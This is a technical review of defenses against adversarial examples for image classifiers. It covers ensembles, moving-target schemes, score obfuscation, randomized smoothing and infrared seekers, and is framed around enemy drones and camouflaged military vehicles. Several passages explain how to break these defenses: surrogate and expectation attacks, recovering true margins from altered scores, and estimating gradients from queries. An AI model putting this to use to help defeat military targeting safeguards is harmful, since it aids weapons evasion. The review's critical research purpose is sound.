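*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) combines two separate attempts to break the defense. The strongest models were not public, so the team trained its own with the published code. These models kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, which matches the results the defense's developers reported for that code. The new attack's drop to 11% on CIFAR-10 therefore starts from 62%, and nobody has run that attack on the 72% model.

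Two checks pointed to gradient masking. The team first plotted how the error changed around an image and found sharp spikes that would mislead PGD, most of which disappeared when the random changes were held fixed. The team then replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example near every image. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

The team then built up an attack from known techniques and measured accuracy after each addition:

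| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Preparing the attack on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the randomness. The attack's largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from preparing the altered images on a version of the model that replaced CrossMax with a simple average, then showing them to the real one. If CrossMax had been the source of real robustness, those images should have failed to fool the real model. The next addition was the expectation attack. For the last row, the team used up to 400 steps with up to 100 draws at each step, and changed the measure of error to the gap between the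 scores of the right class and its closest rival, which often gives PGD a more useful direction.

The second attack used an adaptive version of PGD that started with perturbations three times the permitted size and gradually shrank them to the limit. It reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Using the better of the two attacks on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

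These figures come from only 100 images per dataset. The team ran each test ten times and reported a spread of about two points, which reflects the defense's randomness but not the choice of images. With 100 images, a result of 11% is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 6% to 19%. That uncertainty is much smaller than the 51-point drop, but too large to tell whether the defense does better on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

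The first version of the report was wrong because its code checked each stage of the attack against the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Every stage could therefore add another 8/255, and the final changes were ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the bug, which had made the defense look weaker than it was, as in the 2018 test of activation pruning. The corrected attack is weaker but still removes most of the claimed robustness. The team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack. Military testers could do the same with little effort.

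### An ensemble with a guarantee

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines an ensemble with a certificate, a proof that no change smaller than a stated distance can alter the answer. The more consistently the classifier answers when the defender adds random noise to the image, the larger the guaranteed distance. An opponent doesn't choose that noise, so the members' errors on noisy copies can cancel, much as they do on ordinary images, making the ensemble's answers more consistent.

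CEAR trains five networks, each with a different amount of noise, on the graded probabilities of a "teacher" network instead of right-or-wrong labels. It combines their answers either with a weighted vote, which gives more influence to networks with better certified accuracy, or with a kind of median that limits the effect of outliers. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.5 and the lowest noise setting, the weighted version certifies 49% of images, compared with 37% for a single network and 46% for an earlier ensemble called SWEEN.

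Distance here is measured as He and colleagues measured it. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, so a certificate at 1.75 covers every attack within the usual budget. At 1.75, CEAR certifies 10% of images, compared with 3% for a single network and 6% for SWEEN. The 10% is a guaranteed minimum, apart from a small statistical error, while the 11% left by the attack on CrossMax is only an upper limit. Reaching 10% requires so much noise that CEAR classifies only 47% of images correctly even without an attack. Running its five networks takes about five times as long as running one.

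Sadig and colleagues report that attacks succeed against CEAR only 46% of the time at a budget of 0.03, compared with 60% for SWEEN and 97% for a single network. They attacked the single network directly, but they prepared each ensemble attack on one member and then measured its effect on the whole ensemble. CEAR also adds noise when it classifies an image, to obscure the gradients. A fair comparison would attack all five networks together and average over the noise, and the 46% figure is weak evidence of how CEAR would do in such a test.

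## A moving-target test for forward-deployed systems

Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) combined several of these defenses in *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, presented at MILCOM, a military communications conference. They wanted to protect classifiers that armed forces run in the field, such as those that recognize faces, sort documents or detect objects. They trained a varied ensemble of networks, applied a random affine change to each input (some mix of shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting), and randomized the decision. The public abstract summarizes the lessons but gives no accuracy figures.

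The defense did not work against a white-box adversary, who could bypass the randomized output with a deterministic surrogate. For example, an adversary who has the networks can build a copy of the system that always averages their scores instead of picking one network at random. PGD runs smoothly on the copy, and an image that pushes the average far into the wrong class will probably fool whichever network the real system picks. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar method against CrossMax.

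Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that an attack on the average can fail if the networks' weaknesses conflict. Martin and colleagues found that their networks lacked the diversity the defense needed. They also tested a black-box adversary who trains several surrogate networks and looks for images that fool them together. They concluded that a moving-target defense against such an adversary depends crucially on attacks not transferring between models, a property Roy and colleagues measure with τ in their switching game.

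### Rounds until failure

*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), funded by US Navy and Air Force research offices, tested moving-target defenses as a wargame. In each round the attacker submits an image, and the defender picks a network at random to classify it. If the network is right, the attacker receives that network's gradient and takes one step of projected gradient descent. The attacker wins by causing a mistake, and the defender wins by lasting 20 rounds. The framework allows either side to learn its strategy by trial and error, but both followed fixed rules in the published tests.

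The tests used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and three network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ("hardened") version. These are the average numbers of rounds the attacker needed to win:

| Networks the defender draws from | Rounds |
|---|---|
| One ordinary | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Three ordinary | 4.6 |
| One hardened and one ordinary, same design | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| Two hardened and one ordinary | 6.8 to 6.9 |
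| One hardened | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| Three hardened | 9.7 |

Drawing from three hardened networks instead of one gained the defender only about one extra round. Adding an ordinary network to the pool made the defense weaker than a single hardened network.

The accuracy figures from Ahmed and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the attacker always won. The hardened ResNet-18 classifies 82.6% of ordinary images correctly and 51.6% after ten PGD steps, so about 62% of the images it gets right survive ten steps. The defender should win most games with that network. The table's averages cover only the games the attacker won, so they measure how quickly the defense fails when it does, not how often it holds.

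The team blamed similar gradients for the failures. They compared the changes that the attack made to an image when the defender used ResNet-18 and VGG11 networks, and found that the angles between these changes were only about 15 to 34 degrees. In the earlier linear example, two models' weaknesses conflict only when the angle is above about 74 degrees. But each comparison used a single image, and changes that build up over the same game look alike even if the networks' latest gradients differ. Ahmed and colleagues suggested training the networks to have different gradients, but stronger attacks have since removed most of the robustness of ensembles trained that way.

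### New models made on the device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019) proposed in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* that each device make its own models after delivery, starting from the factory-installed one, so that a model extracted from one unit would not expose the others. They had driver-assistance cameras in mind.

The device copies the factory model, adds random noise to every weight and retrains the copy on stored images until its accuracy stops improving. This takes as little as a quarter of the training needed from scratch. Making 20 models for German road signs took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, an older computer from the same family as the one in the Russian drones. An electric car could make them while charging overnight.

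The device runs the new models on each image and takes the majority answer. If the models disagree too much, it flags a possible attack. Attacks prepared on the factory model fooled a single new model about 7% of the time on handwritten digits and road signs, and 17% on CIFAR-10. With 20 models voting, the device correctly classified up to 98% of the attack images. To save time, it can start with three models drawn at random and run more only if they disagree. When it required full agreement, it used 8.4 models per image on average.

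The alarm is less impressive because more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images set it off when any disagreement could trigger it. On road signs, the defense was almost perfect with a 4% false alarm rate, assuming that a person reviews every flagged image and never makes a mistake.

The attacks in these tests made the smallest change that would fool the factory model, so even a slightly different model often resisted them. Song and colleagues' own measurements show that attacks transfer better as the change gets larger. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reported that small random noise in a network's weights could improve accuracy under transferred attacks by as much as 74%, provided that the attacker wants the smallest possible change, which a crew painting its truck has no reason to want.

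An attacker can also imitate the device. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker may have the factory model, the training images and the noise distribution. With these, the attacker can run the device's own procedure to make a few hundred copies, then run an expectation attack against all of them. Testing only with attacks on the factory model can't show how well the defense would work against this method.

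### Estimating a direction from scores

Some adversaries can't obtain the model but can probe it by sending it images. CSIAC (2022), a US Defense Department information center, listed limits on probing, ensembles and adversarial training as defenses in a webinar on adversarial AI.

Many classifiers return a score for each class. The attacker can subtract the highest wrong score from the right one to get a margin, J, and the attack succeeds when J falls below zero. To find out how to lower it, the attacker adds a small random pattern u, multiplied by a step size μ, and queries again:

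g = [J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ × u

A single pattern gives a poor estimate of the best direction, but the average of g over several dozen patterns approximates the gradient a white-box attacker would compute. The attacker then takes a PGD step that lowers the margin. Other attacks skip the estimate and keep any random change that reduces J. One of these, the Square attack, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every test image with an average of 115 queries.

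Random noise in the scores makes it harder for an attacker to compare queries. Suppose a pattern lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.59, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each reading. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.07, seven times the change the attacker is trying to detect. If the attacker sends each image 200 times and averages the readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.005 and the change becomes detectable. The comparison then takes 400 queries instead of two, and doubling the noise would quadruple that number.

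### Three defenses from 2026

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) describes multiplying the network's raw scores, called logits, by a random number m that changes with every query. The highest score stays highest, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the reported confidence varies randomly. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their ratio changes from 2 to 2ᵐ, which is 1.4 at m = 0.5 and 32 at m = 5.

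They tested the Square attack on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who sends each image one, five or ten times at every step and averages the results. These are the attacker's success rates:

| Defense | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Noise added inside the network | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Noise added to the scores | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
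| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging helps the attacker against every defense, but it helps least against random scaling with m up to 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the randomness.

An attacker may be able to avoid averaging, because every score in a reply is multiplied by the same m. Suppose the logits for "truck", "ground" and "tree" are 6, 4 and 1. The gap between the first two, divided by the gap between the first and third, is 0.4. If m is 10, the logits become 60, 40 and 10, and the ratio is still 0.4. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the label is about to change, so the attacker can try to lower it instead of the margin. This attack requires only precise scores for three or more classes, and Dashtbani and colleagues assume that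 the attacker knows the defense and receives the scaled logits.

In *Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026), Fu, Guo and Luo avoid randomness, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. They first broke AAA, a deterministic defense from 2022 that changes the scores so that the reported margin rises and falls in waves as the true margin shrinks. Their attack alternates between lowering the reported margin until it gets stuck and raising it until it gets stuck again. This cut AAA's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same tactic on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's success rate rose from 46% to 81%.

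Fu and colleagues' own defense divides the margin scale into intervals and each interval into narrow stripes that alternate between two rules. With intervals of length 8, a margin that lies t above the start of its interval appears as either 2.4 + 0.7t or 2.4 − 0.3t above that start. An attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 7 to 6 can therefore see it rise from 0.3 to 6.6. They report that on ImageNet the defense beat both AAA and random noise in the image, even under the most effective adaptive attack they tried.

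But the first rule never gives less than 2.4 and the second never gives more, so anyone who knows the interval length and the 2.4 can tell which rule produced a reading and work backward to the true margin. A reading of 6.6, for example, must come from the first rule, so the true margin is (6.6 − 2.4)/0.7 = 6. The protection therefore works only while both settings stay secret.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) counts random scaling among the defenses that an attacker can overcome by averaging or by making more queries, although it shares an author, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, with the July paper on random scaling. Javeri and colleagues calculate a small change to each image's scores that keeps the top label the same but makes the gradient an attacker would estimate point as far as possible from the true one.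 They report better robustness than rival defenses against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy.

Their theory is weaker than they suggest. The main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the attacker can still be from a solution after a given number of steps, and the defense loosens that limit. This removes a guarantee for the attacker, but it doesn't prove that the attack needs more queries. A consistently reversed gradient would also be as useful to the attacker as a correct one, and an early version of AAA failed because attackers went the other way.

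### A secret split of the classes

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes a classifier with a secret that stays the same from one query to the next. The classifier resembles the error-correcting ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke, except that the attacker doesn't know how the classes are split, as Tramèr's team did.

For each of M networks, the defender flips a coin to assign each class to one of two groups, then trains the network to tell the groups apart. This gives each class a code of M pluses and minuses, one per network. To classify an image, the system looks for a class whose code differs from the networks' answers in less than a fraction r of positions. If there is no such class, the system declines to answer.

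With 200 networks and r = 0.1, the codes for "truck" and "frog" differ in about 100 places. To turn a truck into a frog, the attacker has to flip the outputs of more than 80 of the 100 networks where the codes differ, without knowing what any of them was trained to distinguish. If an image flips only 60, the system returns no label.

The proof works by reduction, as many do in cryptography. Shi and colleagues show that anyone who can fool the whole ensemble can also fool a single network with an unknown random split. Let δ be the share of random splits on which even the best altered image fails to flip such a network. If δ/2 is larger than r, the attacker's chance of fooling the ensemble is less than

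exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

With 200 networks and r = 0.1, the limit is under 2% if δ is 0.4 and 78% if δ is 0.25. If δ is 0.2 or less, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Shi and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that δ is large enough. They supported the assumption with two transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, and a better attack could find a lower value. The assumption also concerns what happens as the number of classes grows. With only ten classes, once "truck" and "frog" are in opposite groups, there are 256 ways to assign the other eight. An attacker with similar training images could train all 256 networks and search for an image that flips most of them.

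The proof covers an attacker who sees only labels and sends all the queries in one batch. The number of queries then hardly matters, and with the figures above even a billion would reveal practically nothing. The proof does not cover an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers. Shi and colleagues report that the defense also held against ten rounds of such queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they exclude attacks that use tens of thousands.

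They also count a refusal to answer as a success for the defender. That makes sense for a face-recognition gate, where a refusal keeps the impostor out. But a truck crew trying to evade a military classifier gains as much from a refusal as from a wrong label, unless an operator then looks at the image.

### Queries and capture in the field

Soldiers watching an enemy drone can see at most whether it attacks, not its scores. Even that is an unreliable clue to the label, since the drone may lose its target or follow an operator's command. The three 2026 defenses leave the label unchanged, so they do nothing against these soldiers. They suit online services, or perhaps a checkpoint camera that displays a match score.

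Attacks that use only labels need far more queries. Shi and colleagues put the number at 10,000 or more for attacks without a surrogate, and each query depends on earlier answers. An army that could watch 20 drones a day react to painted decoys would need 500 days to make 10,000 observations, and its enemy could replace the model in the meantime. A more realistic plan is to prepare a few patterns on surrogates and use the rare observations to choose among them. The result then depends on how well the patterns transfer from the surrogates to the deployed model, as Martin and colleagues found.

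If enemy engineers recover a working drone, they can query its classifier millions of times or copy its weights. Ahmed and colleagues argue that only an insider could get white-box access to most deployed systems. Song and colleagues exclude physical access from their study because an attacker who can reach a car has more direct ways to do harm. Neither argument applies to a weapon that regularly comes down in enemy territory.

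What the enemy gains from a recovered unit depends on what the defense keeps secret:

| Defense | Secret | After the enemy recovers one unit |
|---|---|---|
| A network drawn for each image | The draw | Each draw is still secret, but the enemy has every network and can attack them together |
| Altered scores | The true scores | The enemy reads the true scores |
| Random splits of the classes | The splits | Every unit that uses the same splits is exposed |
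| Models made on each device | That device's weights | Other units' weights are still secret, but the enemy can make similar models |

Giving each drone in a fleet its own models helps because an enemy who recovers one drone doesn't get the exact networks of the next. But under Song and colleagues' scheme, every drone would also carry labeled training images, and the enemy would recover those too. A depot could instead make the models before launch and keep the images at home. Song and colleagues consider this a weaker version of their scheme because the models don't change after launch, but that hardly matters for a drone that flies once.

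Giving each drone different models helps only as long as adversarial patterns computed on one drone's models fail on the others. To measure this, an army could give a red team one drone and the procedure for making its models, let the team paint patterns with no limit on how visible the paint may be, and count how many of the remaining drones the patterns fool.

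## Randomized smoothing, where randomness is averaged out

An enemy who recovers a drone learns much of what the defenses above rely on keeping secret. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, relies on almost no secrets. A theorem guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer, even if the attacker has the network and knows how much noise the defender uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the theorem its standard form.

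### The theorem

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that the defender shifts every pixel value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives answer A on a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and p_A is more than one half. The majority answer is then A for every altered image within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Distance is again the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With the same σ and p_A = 0.7, the radius falls to 0.26. If the defender also knows that no other answer has a probability above p_B, the radius is σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], which can be larger.

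The noisy copies form a cloud centered on the image, and when the attacker alters the image, the whole cloud shifts with it. The attack succeeds once more than half the cloud is in the region where the network is wrong. At p_A = 0.99, only 1% of the cloud starts there. That region fills fastest if it lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary is then 2.33σ from the center of the cloud, and the attacker must move the center that far to put half the cloud behind it. Since a network could have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

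The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a copy a distance of about 28, compared with a radius of 1.16. But the noise spreads that movement over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the copy only 0.5 along the one direction the attacker chooses.

The theorem holds for any network of any size and doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Gradient masking did inflate the results for most of the defenses that other researchers broke.

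### Counting votes

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify a fresh batch of 100,000 noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the answer and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

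The number of copies caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Researchers have used some of the speed of faster hardware to run larger networks. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies on a newer card. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers almost 400 meters in 14 seconds.

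Giving an answer without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of an image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier answered in 0.15 seconds. The laboratory could certify test images in advance and have the device give only quick answers, but then nobody would know the radius around a new image from the field.

Using fewer copies to answer faster also makes the classifier abstain more often. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions, because an alteration slightly smaller than the radius can leave the vote almost evenly split.

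The 99.9% confidence holds only if the attacker chooses the image before the device draws the noise, because an attacker who knew the exact noise could look for an image that fails on those particular noisy copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly assume that the attacker has the network's parameters and the original image, but that the device draws new noise for every query. A recovered drone that draws its noise this way reveals nothing about the noise the next drone will use.

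### How far the guarantee reaches

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, choosing the best noise level for each distance. Sun and colleagues compared newer systems that pass each noisy copy through a denoising network before classifying it:

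| System | No alteration | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, an earlier method that varies the noise | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise extends the guarantee but destroys detail, so the second system classifies fewer ordinary photographs correctly. The first system's certified accuracy drops to zero at a radius of 2.0 because 10,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 for this system. CEAR, the certified ensemble described earlier, faces the same trade-off.

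Dual smoothing chooses a noise level for each image instead of using one for all. One smoothed network picks the level, a second classifies the image at that level, and the system reports the smaller of their two radii. The guarantee still holds because the first network's choice is certified not to change within its own radius. Sun and colleagues emphasize the gains over Multiscale, but in their table plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every distance up to 1.5. A defender who knows which distance matters would do better to pick one noise level for all images.

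These distances are small. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change ten pixels by 80 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. If a truck fills a 20-by-20-pixel square and new paint changes each of its 1,200 color values by 30% of the brightness range, the image moves a distance of about 10, five times the largest distance in the table.

A sharper camera wouldn't close the gap. Doubling the resolution in each direction allows about twice as much noise, which doubles the radius, but the truck then fills four times as many pixels, so the same paint moves the image twice as far.

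A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a painted truck looks enough like bare ground, the system may classify nearly every noisy copy as "ground" and report a large radius for that wrong answer. From a large radius, an analyst can rule out that a small alteration changed the answer, but not that a new coat of paint did.

### Cheaper certificates

Much of the 2026 work tries to reduce the number of noisy copies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the original image, estimate mathematically how noise would spread through it, and draw samples from a simple distribution over the classes. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small computers, including an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which is related to the computer in the Russian drones. Their method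 also avoids training the network on noisy images. Ordinary smoothing needs that training because networks trained without heavy noise usually misclassify very noisy images.

The main weakness is that the estimate treats most of the network as linear around the image. Lin and colleagues justify this for small noise, but noise that moves a CIFAR-10 copy a distance of 28 isn't small. Their confidence limit covers the sampling from the simplified distribution, but if the real network departs from the linear estimate, its true p_A could be lower than the certified one. They offer a theoretical argument that the certificate is valid, but its practical value depends on how accurate the approximation is at realistic noise levels.

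Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their method, ProxC, sets a confidence threshold using a few hundred ordinary, unlabeled images. In the field, the system takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to get a label, then checks one more copy against the threshold to decide whether to trust that label. On ImageNet at a distance of 0.14, ProxC certified 48.5% of images correctly with 51 network runs each, while ordinary smoothing certified 56.1% with 2,000. At a distance of 0.5, the figures were 28.0% for ProxC and 47.6% for ordinary smoothing.

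With this threshold, the system trusts an answer that the attacker has changed on at most 5% of inputs on average, provided the inputs come from the same population as the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the share can exceed 5% within a rare class or after conditions change. Targets are rare in most military imagery, and an enemy can move its trucks to terrain that the calibration images don't include. The researchers suggest using the method for tasks such as auditing datasets, monitoring, or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

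*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical systems because a certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%. It proposes a network whose scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, so its guarantees don't depend on chance. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the largest version, with two billion parameters, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.14. It needs only one network run per image, but smoothing certifies more images at that distance.

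A 0.1% chance of a false certificate matters little for a system that misclassifies a quarter of ordinary photographs. The certified distance is a bigger limitation for both methods. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph, a change of 0.14 shifts each color value by about a tenth of one brightness step.

### Discarding some of the copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the standard formula can certify too large a radius if engineers drop the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the confident votes. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and the network labels 90% of the rest "truck", only 9% of all copies are confident votes for "truck". The theorem applies to the 9%, not the 90%, because the share of copies that pass the filter can change when the attacker shifts the image.

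In their simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The filter discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 vote for label 0, and copies above 1 vote for label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority switches at 0, only 0.1 away. If the discarded copies count as votes for neither label, labels 0 and 1 get 18.4% and 13.6% of all copies, and the two-probability version of the formula gives exactly 0.1.

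That correction always works and requires no extra network runs. The uncorrected formula is also safe if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The filter in the counterexample keeps a region with a gap in the middle, and confidence filters on real networks can do the same. Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a confidence filter that another team had released.

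### Smoothing radar images of vehicles

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on MSTAR, the standard public collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which shows military ground vehicles. They used 50 randomly chosen images from each of ten vehicle classes. SAR builds an image from echoes collected along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite, and a vehicle looks very different from different angles.

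Their method replaces noise with changes of viewpoint. A generative model takes the possibly altered image and the radar's known angles, then synthesizes views of the same vehicle from random other angles. The classifier labels each view, and the majority label becomes the prediction. The team compared this with smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the image.

The attacks included PGD and the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which adds one to three simulated radar reflectors to the vehicle. These are some of the accuracies, with σ and the PGD budgets given as pixel values:

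| Attack | No defense | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.02 | 1 new view | 10 new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 20.0% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| PGD, 0.001 per pixel | 44.0% | 59.6% | 20.4% | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| PGD, 0.005 per pixel | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| OTSA, 1 reflector | 59.2% | 62.9% | 17.4% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| OTSA, 3 reflectors | 30.5% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 75.3% | 85.6% |

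Nearly all the percentages reported for the defended classifier fit a test of 550 images, not the stated 500. Those for the undefended classifier under attack fit 495 images, which is 90% of 550. The team apparently attacked the undefended classifier only on images it had classified correctly. This makes the undefended figures slightly too high by comparison but doesn't change the ranking. It is harder to explain how very faint noise raised accuracy from 90.0% to 99.5% when there was no attack.

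The comparison also puts Gaussian noise at a disadvantage. Changing all 16,384 pixels of a 128-by-128 image by 0.001 moves it a distance of 0.128. With σ = 0.02, the heaviest noise in the test, 100 copies can certify a distance of at most 0.03. Every PGD setting therefore allowed changes much larger than the theorem could cover. The drop to 20% suggests that the classifier, unlike Cohen and colleagues' networks, had not been trained on noisy images. A fair test would train one classifier for each noise level and report the certified radius of each.

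Smoothing by viewpoint has no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on the noise distribution keeping its shape when the image shifts, but here the altered image is an input to the generator, so a small alteration could in principle change every view the generator produces. Brignac and colleagues didn't test this because they prepared their attacks against the classifier alone. Redrawing the vehicle probably removes an alteration that wasn't designed to survive it, which would explain why accuracy hardly falls when the PGD budget grows fivefold.

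An expectation attack, which helped defeat Guo and colleagues' random transformations, would run the generator at many random angles and optimize the altered image against all the views. This would take much more computation, since each view requires many passes through the generator, and the attacker might need to approximate some of the gradients. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, so the 94% is accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

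## Combining different sensors

The defenses described so far all give the classifier one kind of image. Missile designers added a second kind of measurement decades before the first attacks on neural networks, and aircrews have had a long time to develop countermeasures.

### Flares and two-band seekers

A heat-seeking missile follows the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engines and exhaust. Its seeker acts as the classifier and the aircrew as the attacker. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy training text, explains how a flare defeats an early missile. With two hot objects in view, the seeker steers for a point between them, closer to the brighter one. As the flare falls behind, that point moves with it until the aircraft leaves the seeker's field of view. Most of these missiles cannot then search for a target again.

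The flare has to outshine the aircraft, but the most common Navy decoy is a cylinder less than six inches long, so it must be extremely hot. By Planck's law, which relates an object's temperature to its radiation at each wavelength, a surface at 2,000°C radiates about five times as strongly at 2.5 micrometers as at 4.5. For a surface at 400°C, used here to represent hot engine metal, the ratio is only about 0.4. A seeker that measures both bands can reject the object with the higher ratio as the flare. A bigger flare doesn't help, because it raises both readings by the same factor. The seeker can use two detectors with different filters, or one detector behind a spinning disk whose segments pass different bands.

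The best-documented example is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired American missile that entered service in 1981. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *FIM-92A Stinger Weapons System*, the POST version added an ultraviolet detector to the infrared one to help distinguish aircraft from decoys and background clutter. It also used a new scanning pattern and digital signal processing, so the improvement wasn't due to the second band alone. The Army bought almost 600 POST missiles, compared with more than 15,000 of the basic model. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* dates development of the next version, RMP, to 1984. Engineers could change how the RMP rejected flares by reloading its software from outside, without rebuilding the missile.

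Tests in the late 1980s exposed deficiencies in the RMP missile, and the Army rushed it to the Gulf War before finishing a planned 24-shot test of the corrections. Software couldn't fix every problem, and the later Block I upgrade also changed the hardware, including the processor and memory. In November 1996, a helicopter-launched Block I missile destroyed a drone helicopter more than 4.5 kilometers away that was releasing countermeasures, but one successful shot is little evidence of the missile's hit rate.

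The war in Afghanistan provides only limited evidence for two-band seekers. White credits the Stinger, which reached Afghan fighters in 1986, with forcing Soviet aircraft to fly at night or at high altitude. The fighters' earlier missiles, Soviet SA-7bs, could not reject flares. But White doesn't say which Stingers the fighters received, and the production figures suggest that most were the basic model.

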